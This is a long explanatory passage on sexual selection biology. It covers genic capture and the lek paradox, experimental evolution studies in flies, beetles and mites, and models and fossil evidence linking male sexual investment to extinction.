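To tell whether a runaway is possible, biologists need to know both whether preference and ornament are genetically correlated and how steeply survival falls as the ornament grows. They cannot measure the effect on survival in a laboratory that protects its animals from predators and hunger.

Evidence about the past is even harder to obtain. A runaway that uses up the genetic variation in the ornament also removes the ornament's correlation with the preference, so a species with an enormous tail and no measurable correlation today could have had a strong one when the tail was evolving. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that mate choice may persist even if the correlation exists only intermittently. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because finding no correlation now doesn't show that there was none before.

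A runaway would also be hard to recognise while it was happening. In the earlier flock, tails grew by 2.5 cm in the first ten generations of a runaway, and by 1.6 cm over the same period in the population settling back to equilibrium. In an experiment as long as Roff's, a researcher could easily mistake one for the other.

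## Studies of condition: do ornaments reflect the whole genome?

Calling time in Roff's crickets was still heritable, although females favour males that call for longer. If females have had this preference for many generations, it should have left little heritable variation. This puzzle is known as the lek paradox. Rowe and Houle proposed an answer they called genic capture in their 1996 paper, *The lek paradox and the capture of genetic variance*.

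Their answer depends on condition, the pool of resources an individual has gained and can use for growth, survival and display. A large ornament does less harm to males in good condition, as in Grafen's account of honesty, so ornament size should evolve to depend on condition. Condition depends on genes for digestion, eyesight, immunity and much else, so an ornament that depends on condition varies with genes all over the genome.

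### How an ornament captures variation

Rowe and Houle write the size of an ornament as

*T* = *a* + *bC*,

where C is condition, *a* is the part of the ornament that does not depend on condition, and *b* is how much the ornament grows for each extra unit of condition. They assume that different genes affect each of the three. The genetic variance of the ornament is then approximately

G_T = G_a + *b*²G_C + C²G_b,

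with *b* and C at their population averages. The first and last terms come from genes specific to the ornament, and female choice can use these up. The middle term comes from the genes for condition.

Suppose the birds in a flock have an average condition of 10 units, with a genetic standard deviation of 1 unit, or 10% of the average. Rowe and Houle give about the same percentage for life-history traits such as fertility. Suppose also that *a* averages 20 cm, with a genetic variance of 1 cm², and that *b* does not vary.

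| Extra tail per unit of condition (*b*) | Average tail | Variance from condition (*b*²G_C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 20 cm | 0 cm² |
| 0.5 cm | 25 cm | 0.25 cm² |
| 1 cm | 30 cm | 1 cm² |
| 2 cm | 40 cm | 4 cm² |

Doubling *b* quadruples the variance from condition. Even if choice meanwhile removes all the variance in *a*, the flock's genetic variance rises from 1 cm² when tails average 20 cm to 4 cm² when they average 40 cm. The standard deviation stays at 5% of the average. This fits a review that Rowe and Houle cite, which found at least as much genetic variation in ornaments, relative to their size, as in other body parts.

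Female choice also removes variation in the genes that affect condition, and in Rowe and Houle's account mutation replaces it. Suppose a harmful version of a gene arises in one newborn in 100,000, and its carriers leave 1% fewer young. Its frequency will settle at about one in 1,000, where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. If this were the only gene that affected condition, 999 males in 1,000 would be equally good, and females would gain almost nothing by choosing. But if 5,000 such genes affect condition, and each bird has one copy of each, the average bird carries five harmful versions, and about nine birds in ten carry between two and eight. If female choice doubled the selection against every harmful version, the average would fall to 2.5, but males would still differ.

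Rowe and Houle point out that traits closely tied to fitness have low heritability mainly because the environment affects them so much. Biologists had long taken this low heritability as evidence that the traits have little genetic variation.

Their evidence for genetic variation in condition itself was indirect. If animals differed genetically only in how many resources they gained, those with more young would also tend to live longer. They would tend to die sooner if the only genetic differences were in how animals divided the same resources. Genetic correlations between life-history traits are generally near zero, which suggests that both kinds of difference matter about equally.

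### Poor food and shared genes

The simplest test of condition dependence is to raise animals on different diets and measure the ornament. Poor food usually makes the whole animal smaller, so the result supports condition dependence only if the ornament shrinks more than ordinary body parts do.

Cotton, Fowler and Pomiankowski (2004), in *Condition dependence of sexual ornament size and variation in the stalk-eyed fly*, varied how much food fly larvae received. The ornament is the male's eyespan, the distance between his eyes. Females also have eyestalks, though shorter ones, so the same structure can be compared in both sexes. Male eyespan depended on food more strongly than female eyespan or non-sexual traits did. According to *Condition, not eyespan, predicts contest outcome in female stalk-eyed flies, Teleopsis dalmanni*, condition predicts which female wins a fight, but eyespan does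 not.

A diet experiment shows that *b* is above zero, but the experimenter creates the differences in condition, and genic capture also requires genetic differences. *Condition-dependent signalling of genetic variation in stalk-eyed flies* compared different genotypes on foods of varying quality. Males of some genotypes grew a large eyespan on every food, while males of others grew a smaller one as the food got worse. Genotypes also differed in how female eyespan and the wings of both sexes responded to food, but body size entirely explained those differences. It did not explain the differences in male eyespan, so a female can learn something about a male's genes from his eyespan that she could not learn from his size.

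Rogers, Denniff and colleagues (2008), in *Male sexual ornament size is positively associated with reproductive morphology*, found that males with larger eyespans are also more fertile. A female may therefore prefer them simply because they fertilize more of her eggs, rather than for those genes.

To find out whether condition and display share genes, biologists have to compare relatives. In *Towards a resolution of the lek paradox* (2001), Kotiaho, Simmons and Tomkins did this with a dung beetle whose females prefer males that court at a high rate. Courtship rate depended on condition, condition varied genetically, and the two traits were genetically correlated, as genic capture requires. In *Genic capture and resolving the lek paradox*, Tomkins, Radwan and colleagues complained that few researchers had tested genic capture rigorously and that most had neglected the genetics of condition.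 A genetic correlation also doesn't show how many genes are involved or whether they vary because of harmful mutations.

### Inbreeding in bulb mites

Inbreeding can reveal harmful mutations. Many are partly recessive, so an animal with one harmful copy of a gene suffers less than an animal with two. Mating brothers with sisters produces more animals with two harmful copies, so families with more hidden mutations should decline more when inbred.

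Łukasiewicz, Niśkiewicz and Radwan (2020), in *Sexually selected male weapon is associated with lower inbreeding load*, used the bulb mite, which has two kinds of male. Fighters have a thickened, sharp third pair of legs, with which they kill rivals, and scramblers have ordinary legs. The weapon is heritable, costly and condition-dependent, so the logic of genic capture applies to it as it does to an ornament. They founded lines from fighters or scramblers and mated brothers with sisters for four generations. They then compared inbred females from 19 fighter lines and 14 scrambler lines with outbred females, whose parents came from different lines of the same type. Their statistical model gives these average numbers of eggs per female in seven days, for females mated to fighters:

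| | Outbred females | Inbred females |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter lines | 75 | 62 |
| Scrambler lines | 108 | 54 |

Inbreeding halved egg production in the scrambler lines but reduced it by only about a sixth in the fighter lines. Fighters therefore seem to carry fewer harmful recessive mutations. Part of the difference may have arisen during the experiment, because only fighters fathered each new generation in the fighter lines, and these males were probably in better condition.

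Outbred females from fighter lines laid fewer eggs than those from scrambler lines, so genes associated with the weapon seem to harm daughters. This is a problem for the idea that females gain good genes by choosing fighters, because in a population with little inbreeding the harm could outweigh the benefit of having fewer harmful mutations.

Genes that help sons and harm daughters could also preserve variation, because selection in one sex opposes selection in the other. Parrett et al. (2023) tested this by crossing bulb mite lines in many combinations. They found strong heritable variation in the weapon but no evidence that conflict between the sexes maintains it. The harm to daughters may therefore reduce what a female gains by mating with a fighter, but it does not seem to explain why both kinds of male persist.

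### Harmful mutations in sequenced genomes

*Experimental Evolution Under Biased Sex Ratios* (Chmielewski, Parrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Jonathan Parrett and colleagues sequenced bulb mite genomes. Parrett's team bred some populations for fighters and others for scramblers until nearly every male was of the chosen kind. After 45 generations, inbreeding reduced egg production more in the scrambler populations, as in the 2020 study. Genetic variants that were rare at the start, and therefore probably harmful, were more common in the scrambler populations. The two kinds of population differed consistently at about 24,000 sites in the genome.

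Genic capture predicts this if armed males also carry fewer harmful mutations. But fighters, unlike scramblers, kill each other, so these fights may have removed males with many mutations from the fighter populations. In the 2026 experiment, Chmielewski and colleagues varied the ratio of males to females but used equal numbers of fighters and scramblers in every population. More males per female did not speed up the loss of rare variants, and only one site differed consistently. Selection on the weapon or through fights therefore seems to have mattered more than competition for mates in general, although changing the sex ratio may only weakly alter that competition.

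In *Molecular evidence supports a genic capture resolution of the lek paradox*, Dugand, Tomkins and Kennington (2019) bred some fruit fly populations from males that succeeded in mating and others from males that failed. After 14 generations, they sequenced the flies. Genetic variance fell in the first group and rose in the second.

This asymmetry is informative because a gene contributes most variance when its two versions are equally common. If their frequencies are *q* and 1 − *q*, the contribution is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*). Suppose a harmful version starts at 5%. If breeding from successful males reduces it to 1%, *q*(1 − *q*) falls from 0.048 to 0.010, and if breeding from unsuccessful males raises it to 20%, *q*(1 − *q*) rises to 0.16. If both versions had started at 50%, perhaps because each had some advantage, a shift in either direction would have reduced the variance. The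 flies' response therefore suggests that males differ in mating success largely because of rare, harmful mutations. The changes were spread across the genome and involved no consistent set of functions, as expected if selection acted on overall condition.

In *Predicted deleterious mutations reveal the genetic architecture of male reproductive success*, Chen, Soulsbury and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of 190 wild male black grouse, which gather on leks, from five sites in central Finland where observers had recorded matings from 2002 to 2012. They classed a mutation as probably harmful if it changed a position in the genome that has varied little among bird species. The average male carried about 120,800 such mutations. Males with more of them mated less often over their lives, but the number of mutations explained only about 2% of the variation in mating success.

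Chen and colleagues then looked for the traits through which mutations reduce mating. They measured three behaviours (lek attendance, fighting, and distance from the lek's centre) and three ornaments (the lyre-shaped tail, the combs above the eyes, and the blue of the plumage). Males with more harmful mutations attended the lek less, and males who attended less mated less often. None of the ornaments linked mutations to mating in this way.

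The result for attendance is tentative, because the estimated effect is barely distinguishable from zero and a second method of predicting harmful mutations did not reproduce it. Hens also may not judge attendance at all, since they cannot mate with an absent male whatever they prefer. Chen and colleagues consider their findings consistent with genic capture, because regular attendance is exhausting and depends on condition. They suggest that the ornaments may depend more on age and on a few specific genes, such as those for processing pigments. In black grouse, there is therefore some evidence that display behaviour reflects the whole genome, but none that plumage does.

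If males with fewer harmful mutations mate more, populations should lose such mutations faster under strong sexual selection. Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026) report this effect in flour beetles in *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*.

### What counts as condition?

Rowe and Houle define condition as a pool of resources, which nobody can measure directly. Field biologists usually estimate it from energy stores, often using residual mass, which is how much heavier or lighter an animal is than expected for its size. *Body Morphology, Energy Stores, and Muscle Enzyme Activity* describes the objections to this measure and cites a broader definition, the capacity to keep essential cellular processes working well. Age, parasites and poisons all affect condition in this sense, so an animal with large fat stores may still be in poor condition.

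The broad definition is closer to the theory but, as Prum would object, makes negative results easy to explain away. Sequencing partly avoids this problem, because researchers can count probable mutations without deciding how to measure condition. But they still have to guess which mutations do harm. The two prediction methods used on the black grouse gave almost unrelated rankings of the same males, with a correlation of 0.13.

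The number of genes behind an ornament also varies between species. Lindsay and colleagues note that a single gene controls some display traits, while many affect others. *Quantitative genetics of breeding coloration in sand lizards* concludes that genic capture is unlikely to maintain the genetic variation in these lizards' colours, so genic capture does not resolve the lek paradox in every species.

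Abundant variation in an ornament doesn't guarantee that choosing is worthwhile, either. Suppose females prefer males that are both loud and quick to repeat their call, but every gene that makes a male louder also slows his call. Loudness and speed may each be highly heritable even though no male has genes for a better combination. Hine, Chenoweth and Blows (2004), in *Multivariate quantitative genetics and the lek paradox*, suggest that sexual selection in the fruit fly *Drosophila serrata* may have used up the genetic variation in the combination of traits that females prefer. According to *A Paradox of Genetic Variance in Epigamic Traits*, heritable ornaments in red deer and guppies did not respond to selection, possibly because genes for larger ornaments reduce the fitness of females.

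### Other answers to the lek paradox

A full answer has to explain both why males still differ and why females still gain by choosing. Trade-offs can explain why males differ without explaining why females gain. If genes for a larger ornament reduce survival just enough to cancel the benefit of extra matings, both large and small ornaments can persist, but a female's young are no fitter for having a highly ornamented father.

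Parasites could explain both. William Hamilton and Marlene Zuk proposed in 1982 that hosts and parasites keep changing which genes are best. When most birds carry a gene that protects them from one strain of parasite, a strain that evades this protection spreads, and a previously rare resistance gene becomes valuable. Females who choose the healthiest-looking males get whichever gene works at the time for their young, and it never becomes universal because the parasites change again. The cycle has to be slow enough for a father's resistance gene to still work when his young need it.

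Other proposals describe how differences between males could grow. Wolf, Harris and Royle, in *The capture of heritable variation for genetic quality through social competition*, add competition to genic capture. If a strong chick takes food from a weak one, a small genetic difference between them can become a large difference in condition. Andrew Pomiankowski and Anders Møller suggested in 1995 that mating success rises ever more steeply with ornament size. A male with an unusually large ornament then gains more than a male with an unusually small one loses, so selection favours genes that make ornaments more variable. Rowe and Houle object that larger ornaments eventually reduce survival enough to stop further exaggeration, after which selection favours less variation. Field crickets that call for longer, for example, attract more females but also more of the parasitic flies that find crickets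 by their song.

In *Beauty beacon*, Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca (2023) try to solve the paradox for an arbitrary ornament. They imagine a genie who pins a picture of a male to a tree beside a lek and changes it every few seasons. Choosy females mate with the male who most resembles the picture, and their sons are attractive for as long as that picture stays up. If the picture never changed, all males would eventually match it and choice would become useless, as in the ordinary Fisher process. Changing it gives females a new target before males become too alike.

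In Ryabko and colleagues' simulation, the male ornament usually has 100 features, each with two possible forms, and the picture, or beacon, is a random pattern of the same kind. In some runs the whole beacon changes at fixed intervals, such as every 50 generations, and in others a few features change at a time. Choosy females spread even when choosing killed more than 25% of them, and once established, they persisted even when it killed over 35%. The researchers consider such death rates biologically implausible and use them only to show how strong the effect is.

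They argue that in nature, any unpredictable event that all females can observe, such as a change in the weather, would serve the same purpose as the genie. Females would only need to share an inherited rule that translates the event into a favourite ornament. They do not identify such a rule in any real species. In another version, each female constructs her own beacon by averaging a second set of features in the males she meets. This version works well when each feature mutates at a rate of 1% per generation, but much worse at lower rates. In the model, each chick also inherits its whole ornament from one parent, so it is uncertain whether the effect would be as strong in animals that inherit a mixture of both parents' features.

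### When an arbitrary ornament becomes informative

Genic capture blurs the distinction between arbitrary and informative ornaments. Suppose 20 cm tails begin to lengthen through the Fisher process while *b* is still zero, so a hen can't judge a male's condition from his tail. As tails become burdensome, males in good condition can sustain longer ones, and *b* rises. Hens whose preference originally had nothing to do with health then choose males with better genes. If G_a stays at 1 cm², the genetic correlation between tail length and condition is 0.45 when *b* is 0.5 and 0.89 when *b* is 2.

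This change also strengthens the preference's indirect advantage, which is proportional to the genetic correlation between ornament and fitness in Kirkpatrick and Barton's formula. Rowe and Houle expect genic capture to also speed up the joint evolution of ornament and preference, because a more variable ornament responds faster to selection. But that does not necessarily make a runaway more likely. In Lande's model, a runaway requires a large ratio of G_tp, the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, to G_t, the ornament's genetic variance. If G_t quadruples while the genetic correlation between ornament and preference stays the same, G_tp only doubles, so the ratio falls by half.

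Rowe and Houle expect ornaments to become informative in this way whether the preference began through direct benefits, the Fisher process or a handicap. Condition dependence is therefore not evidence that an ornament evolved as a handicap. The choice of trait may also have been arbitrary, since the same process could have given the males a long crest instead of a long tail.

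## Laboratory populations evolved under strong and weak sexual selection

If a male's mating success depends on genes throughout his genome, competition for mates should affect the health of the whole population, including females. Biologists test this with experimental evolution, dividing one laboratory stock into several populations and breeding them for dozens of generations under different mating rules. In some populations, they pair each female with a randomly chosen male, which removes mate choice and competition between males. In others, several males compete for each female. They then raise animals from all the populations under the same conditions and compare their survival and the number of young they produce. Each mating rule needs more than one population, because a small population can also change by chance.

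### Purging or harm?

Theory gives two opposing reasons to expect populations under strong and weak sexual selection to differ. One is that sexual selection should reduce the mutation load, the loss of average fitness that harmful mutations cause. Whitlock and Agrawal (2009), in *Purging the genome with sexual selection*, explain why this might happen with little harm to the population. A population's growth depends mainly on how many young its females produce. If a male with many harmful mutations fails to mate, another male fertilises the eggs, so the population loses the first male's mutations without losing any young.

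In the earlier flock with 5,000 genes for condition, the average bird carried five harmful versions, each of which reduced its number of young by 1%. Suppose competition for mates raises that loss to 2% in males only. The average loss per harmful version across both sexes is then 1.5%, and the average bird carries 3.3 harmful versions. Females now lose about 3.3% of their young to mutations instead of 5%, although selection on females has not changed.

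More generally, if each newborn has on average *U* new harmful mutations, the mean fitness of females is about

exp(−*U s*_f / *s̄*)

times that of females without mutations. Here *s*_f is the strength of selection against a mutation in females and *s̄* is the average over both sexes. In Whitlock and Agrawal's example, *U* is 1 and selection is twice as strong in males, so *s*_f/*s̄* is two thirds. Mean fitness is then 51%, compared with 37% if selection were equally strong in both sexes, which is an improvement of 40%.

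Sexual selection can purge harmful mutations if healthy males mate more, whether females prefer them or just find them harder to fend off. Evidence of purging is therefore not evidence that females choose honest ornaments. But if males win mates through an ornament unrelated to their condition, female choice will not purge harmful mutations.

Males may also add to the mutation load. Whitlock and Agrawal report that the mutation rate in birds and mammals is 3 to 10 times as high in males as in females, partly because making sperm takes more cell divisions. If sexual selection caused this excess, selection against mutations would have to be stronger in males by an even larger factor to reduce the load. However, Whitlock and Agrawal found little evidence that species with more sexual selection have higher mutation rates overall.

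The pessimistic prediction comes from sexual conflict. A male whose mate will soon mate with others can gain by making her lay more eggs now, even if she dies sooner. Selection then favours harmful males and resistant females, and the population produces fewer young. Under lifelong monogamy, a male who shortens his mate's life has fewer young himself, so males should become milder and females should lose their resistance.

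### Fruit flies under lifelong monogamy

Holland and Rice (1999), in *Experimental removal of sexual selection reverses intersexual antagonistic coevolution*, tested the pessimistic prediction in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, whose females normally mate with several males. They kept two populations with one male per female in each vial, and two with three males per female. In every generation, 100 females per population contributed young. After 47 generations, males from the monogamous populations harmed their mates less, and females from those populations were less able to withstand harmful males. The monogamous populations' net reproductive rate, which combines survival and fertility, was also about 30% higher than that of the others.

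Critics suggested that the monogamous flies had changed because they were more inbred or had evolved smaller bodies. In reply, Rice and Holland (2005) calculated in *Experimentally enforced monogamy* that the effective population size, which determines how fast inbreeding builds up, was 200 for the monogamous populations and about 239 for the others. This difference is too small to matter over 47 generations. Inbreeding should also have made the monogamous flies less fertile, but their reproductive rate rose.

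Their answer on body size is less complete. They repeated their seven significant tests with body weight in place of the mating treatment, and weight predicted the result in only one. This supports their conclusion that monogamy made males less harmful. But the exception was net reproductive rate, the best measure of how the whole population was doing. With only four populations, it is hard to tell whether monogamy or body weight accounts for the 30%.

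A longer experiment supports the finding about males. In *Sexual conflict drives male manipulation of female postmating responses in Drosophila melanogaster*, Hollis, Koppik and colleagues (2019) enforced random monogamy for more than 150 generations. Males repeatedly evolved to manipulate females less, which affected when females reproduced and how their gene activity changed after mating.

### Flour beetles inbred to extinction

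Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues (2015), in *Sexual selection protects against extinction*, found the opposite effect on reproduction in the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. They ran two experiments for about seven years, both starting in 2005. One varied the ratio of males to females, and the other compared monogamy with groups of five males and one female. Each treatment had three populations, making 12 in all.

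They then founded 216 families from these populations and mated brothers with sisters for up to 20 generations. This inbreeding exposes harmful recessive mutations, as it did in the bulb mites of the previous section. A family counted as extinct when it failed to produce adult offspring of both sexes.

| Adults in each generation | Generations of evolution | Families inbred | Average generations to extinction |
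|---|---|---|---|
| 90 males, 10 females | 54 | 84 | 9.2 |
| 10 males, 90 females | 54 | 84 | 6.5 |
| Five males with each female | 45 | 24 | 8.5 |
| One male with each female | 45 | 24 | 6.2 |

None of the 108 families with a history of weak sexual selection bred beyond the tenth generation. Of the 108 with a history of strong sexual selection, eight were still breeding after 20 generations.

Differences in earlier inbreeding could have skewed the results, so Lumley and colleagues chose beetle numbers that gave both treatments within each experiment the same theoretical effective population size. They also examined 13 genetic markers in 628 beetles and found no difference in diversity between the treatments. The main limit is that families from the same population share a history, which leaves only six independent cases of strong selection and six of weak, though the results agreed across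 both experiments.

Even without inbreeding, pairs from the populations with five males per female produced about 30% more young than pairs from the monogamous populations. In the flies, monogamy had raised reproduction by about the same percentage. Sexual conflict might explain the contrast, if male flies harm their mates much more than male flour beetles do. Duration doesn't explain it, because the experiments lasted almost equally long. Lumley and colleagues say that their beetles show no sign of lasting effects of conflict, and they bred all the beetles monogamously for two generations before testing them. In the monogamous flies, less harmful males could have raised reproduction enough to hide any increase in mutation load.

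If purging explains the beetles' survival, populations under stronger sexual selection should carry fewer harmful mutations. Pointer and colleagues sequenced 84 beetles from the monogamous and five-male populations after 156 generations. Beetles from the five-male populations carried fewer mutations that cut a protein short or probably damage it. The two groups did not differ in probably harmless changes to proteins or in overall genetic variation. The difference in harmful mutations did not extend to the X chromosome, where mutations that cut a protein short were slightly more common in the five-male populations.

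A population's estimated mutation load also predicted how soon its families had died out in the earlier inbreeding test, slightly better than its mating system did. This is expected under purging, but the effects of load and mating system are hard to separate because there were only six populations and their loads differed along with their mating systems. The genomes also came from beetles that lived about 100 generations after the test. Pointer and colleagues caution that purging may be limited to small populations, where inbreeding exposes recessive mutations to selection. In Chmielewski and colleagues' bulb mites, changing the sex ratio did not speed up the loss of rare variants.

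### Combining the experiments

Results from other species are just as mixed. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers can directly test whether sexual selection helps remove a known harmful mutation that they have introduced. *Courtship Song Does Not Increase the Rate of Adaptation* reports that it did in 10 of 21 cases. *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* describes an experiment on dung beetles that researchers had irradiated to cause mutations, in which two generations of sexual selection almost restored male strength to normal. However, strength helps males win mates, so its recovery is weak evidence of better survival or fertility. The females in that experiment also became more productive.

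Experiments on bulb mites have had mixed results. Sexual selection improved the fitness of irradiated populations, but the benefit was not detectable when natural selection on survival and fertility was also acting. *Sexual selection and environmental change* cites one experiment in which sexual selection did not help these mites in a new environment and another in which it helped them cope with heat. The mites' aggressive fighter males may help explain why the effect varies. Łukasiewicz and colleagues' fighter lines seemed to carry fewer harmful mutations, but their outbred females were less fertile.

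Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman (2019), in *Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness*, combined 459 results from 65 experiments. They expressed each result as the difference between treatments, measured in standard deviations. A positive value meant that stronger sexual selection improved the trait.

| Type of trait | Examples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
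|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Direct measures of population fitness | Female reproductive success, survival of young, extinction rate | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Immunity | | −0.42 | −0.64 to −0.20 |

An effect of 0.13 is small. If the trait follows a bell curve, the average animal from a population with stronger sexual selection does better than about 55% of animals from a population with weaker sexual selection. A second statistical method gave the same average for the direct measures but a wider interval that included zero. Small studies also reported large benefits more often than expected, perhaps because those that find no benefit are harder to publish. Sexual selection therefore seems to help laboratory populations slightly on average, but the benefit could be smaller than the estimate or absent.

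The average also conceals large differences. About 95% of the variation between results was more than sampling error would produce, and much of it lay between studies. The number of generations made no detectable difference. Sex and environment did, as the averages from Cally and colleagues' model show:

| | Benign conditions | Stressful conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Traits measured in females | 0.30 | 0.41 |
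| Traits measured in males | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Stressful conditions included unfamiliar food, high temperatures and extra mutations. One theory predicts the larger benefit to females under stress. In a stable environment, selection uses up variation in genes that affect both sexes alike, so the remaining variation is mostly in genes that help one sex and harm the other. When conditions change, many genes again have the same effect in both sexes, so daughters gain more from their fathers' success. The theory doesn't explain why males benefited less under stress.

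The larger benefit to females is also odd, since the experimenters mainly changed selection on males. Cally and colleagues suggest that the usual experimental design may partly explain this. A mediocre male can father many young if the few rivals in his vial are worse, whereas a female's output is measured against that of every female in the population. Better genes may therefore improve female performance more than male performance.

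### Is selection stronger on males?

Purging harmful mutations with little loss to the population requires stronger selection against them in males than in females. Males often vary more than females in how many young they have, but much of that variation could be luck, such as being nearby when a female arrives. *Stronger net selection on males across animals*, a 2021 comparison in eLife, therefore looked at genetic differences. It combined 101 pairs of estimates from 26 species, each pair covering males and females of the same species under the same conditions.

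Males had more genetic variation in reproductive success than females. As a percentage of the average number of young, their genetic standard deviation was about 9 points higher. For lifespan, the sexes showed no clear difference. This fits sexual selection, which should affect the number of young more than length of life. The gap in reproductive success was about 12 points in polygamous species and absent in monogamous ones, but the sample included only six monogamous species, all vertebrates.

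Greater genetic variation in males helps females only if the genes that make males successful are also good for females. A gene that makes males harm their mates would also add to the variation in male success. Only a few of the studies had measured whether the same genes raise reproductive success in both sexes, and they showed no consistent pattern.

### From the vial to the wild

Experimental evolution can establish cause, because the experimenter changes the mating system and keeps other conditions the same. It is much less informative about ornaments that reduce survival in the wild. Lumley and colleagues' beetles had unlimited food and no predators, so a display that used a lot of energy or attracted predators would have done its bearers little harm. A population with such a display could thrive in the laboratory and decline in the wild, so biologists also study extinction using fossils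 and comparisons of living species.

The sheltered conditions could distort the results in either direction. A female in a vial can't leave a male who harasses her, so the experiments may exaggerate the harm males do. However, Lumley and colleagues expect differences in mutation load to appear larger in nature, where conditions are harsher and more varied.

The treatments are also extreme. Random, lifelong monogamy removes nearly all sexual selection, while most wild species have at least some. A benefit from some sexual selection doesn't imply that more is always better. It doesn't show that displays provide the benefit either, since males in these experiments can also win by fighting, searching harder or producing better sperm. The fruit fly study of courtship song examined one display and found that song did not speed up adaptation to a stressful temperature.

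Most of the species are small invertebrates that breed quickly in captivity, and researchers keep them at densities where males constantly meet rivals. In a shrinking wild population, males may have few rivals, and Whitlock and Agrawal point out that sexual selection could be least effective where harmful mutations most threaten survival. But it could also become stronger if mating success depends on finding scarce females. In the one experiment they found that compared densities, selection was stronger at high density for some mutations and at low density for others.

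## Fossils and species comparisons: sexual selection and extinction

A trait spreads if individuals with it leave more offspring than their rivals, even if the population as a whole then produces fewer. Over many generations, costly sexual traits could therefore make a species more likely to die out.

### How sexual selection can endanger a population

Food that a male uses to make antlers or sperm is not available for fat, growth or defence against disease. If this harms only males, the population may not shrink. In Kirkpatrick's model, for example, every female still mates, so the number of young stays the same. The risk of extinction is greater if females are harmed too, such as when large males eat food that females need.

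Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, use a model of deer on an island to show that large males can either lower or raise the number of females the island supports. Grass grows at a fixed rate, and more deer die when it is scarce. With the values they chose for grass growth and births, the island supports 279 females if both sexes eat equally and die at the same rate. If males are larger and eat 50% more, it supports only 223. If these large males also die at twice the rate of females, it supports 319, because fewer males compete with them for grass.

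A second danger is skewed mating. If 50 males and 50 females contribute equally to the next generation, the effective population size is 100. If five of the males father all the young, it falls to 4 × 5 × 50 / (5 + 50), or about 18, and inbreeding builds up more than five times as fast. Females can partly prevent this by avoiding relatives or inbred males. Kokko and Brooks cite black grouse, whose inbred males perform poorly on leks and attract few females.

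Sexual selection may also slow a population's recovery when the environment changes. If food becomes scarce, a smaller ornament may be best for survival, but males with large ornaments still get more mates. But if females choose healthy-looking males when a new parasite arrives, genes for resistance spread faster. Males may also grow smaller ornaments in hard times without any genetic change.

Martínez-Ruiz and Knell (2017), in *Sexual selection can both increase and decrease extinction probability*, simulated populations in which population size and genetics affect each other. In many cases, sexual selection made small populations more likely to die out, because they were more exposed to chance fluctuations in births and deaths. It made large populations less likely to die out, because they adapted faster.

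### Evolutionary suicide

Evolutionary suicide occurs when a population evolves towards extinction even though its environment stays the same. Kokko and Brooks argue that male ornaments and weapons are very unlikely to cause it if they harm only the males that bear them. A male's lifetime success is his number of matings per year multiplied by the number of years he breeds. If large antlers shorten his breeding life to a tenth, he needs more than ten times as many matings per year to do better than a male with small antlers. But as large-antlered males die off, the remaining males meet many unmated females and few rivals, so a male with large antlers is unlikely to keep such a big advantage. Smaller antlers should therefore start to spread before the population runs out of males.

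The argument can fail if the environment changes. Suppose an occasional catastrophe kills every large-antlered male but spares some small-antlered ones. The population dies out only if all its males have large antlers when the catastrophe comes. Otherwise, the survivors start again with small antlers. In Kokko and Brooks's example, a successful mutation for large antlers appears every 100 years on average and takes another 500 years to spread to every male. If catastrophes happen at random, *T* years apart on average, the expected time to extinction is (*T* + 100)e^(500/*T*) years.

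| Average time between catastrophes | Expected time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 3.3 million years |
| 100 years | 30,000 years |
| 600 years | 1,600 years |
| 10,000 years | 10,600 years |

In the model, frequent catastrophes protect the population because large antlers rarely have time to spread to every male. Very rare catastrophes almost always destroy the population, but only after it has survived for a long time. These results depend on the assumption that small-antlered males cope better with catastrophes, which may be false if large antlers indicate good condition.

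Evolutionary suicide is possible even in a constant environment if a gene that benefits males harms females. Kokko and Brooks consider a gene that gives males five times as many matings but gives females 70% fewer young. It settles at a frequency of 59%, and the average female then has about 59% as many young as a female without the gene. If a female without it raises 1.75 daughters, the population still grows by about 3% per generation. If she raises 1.65, the population shrinks by about 3% per generation until it disappears. The decline doesn't make the gene rarer, because the advantage to males depends on the gene's frequency, not on population size.

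Kokko and Brooks don't know why this doesn't regularly drive species extinct. Females may evolve resistance quickly enough to prevent extinction. Or such extinctions may be common, and the species alive today are the ones that escaped.

### Ten times the extinction rate in fossil ostracods

Fossils record actual extinctions, but palaeontologists can rarely tell males from females. Cytheroid ostracods, tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, are an exception. Males have longer shells for their height than females do, apparently to make room for copulatory organs that can take up a third of the body. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism in Cyprideis*, tested this explanation in a living genus. The size difference between male and female shells correlated with the size of the male genitalia, and most strongly with the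 size of the muscular pump that moves the sperm. Researchers can therefore use fossil shells to estimate roughly how much males invested in reproduction.

Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, applied this to 93 ostracod species that lived in what is now Mississippi about 84 to 66 million years ago. Males ranged from 30% larger than females to 20% smaller. They had direct measurements of the sex difference for 69 species, and assigned the other 24 the average for their genus or family. They recorded which species occurred in each of 71 samples spanning 17.5 million years.

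A species may survive long after its last known fossil, so the study estimated extinction with a method that ecologists use on marked animals. If a species normally turns up in half of all samples but is missing from five in a row, it has probably died out, because the chance of missing it five times if it were still alive is 1 in 32. If it normally turns up in one sample in ten, five absences are weak evidence of extinction, because they would occur 59% of the time even if it were still alive. The method estimates the chances of preservation and extinction together, and allows the chance of extinction to depend on the species' traits.

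Martins and colleagues compared 576 statistical models, which differed in what they allowed to affect extinction, the origin of new species and preservation. Of the 20 models with appreciable support, 19 made extinction depend on the difference between the sexes. Such models received 99.3% of the total statistical support. The predicted extinction rates were:

| Male investment | Extinctions per million years | Expected duration of the species | Chance of extinction within a million years |
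|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.64 | 1.6 million years | 47% |
| Lowest | 0.06 | 15.5 million years | 6% |

The tenfold difference is a prediction for the two extremes, assuming a species of average abundance in the largest family. Most species fall in between. The evidence was more consistent for differences in shape than in size.

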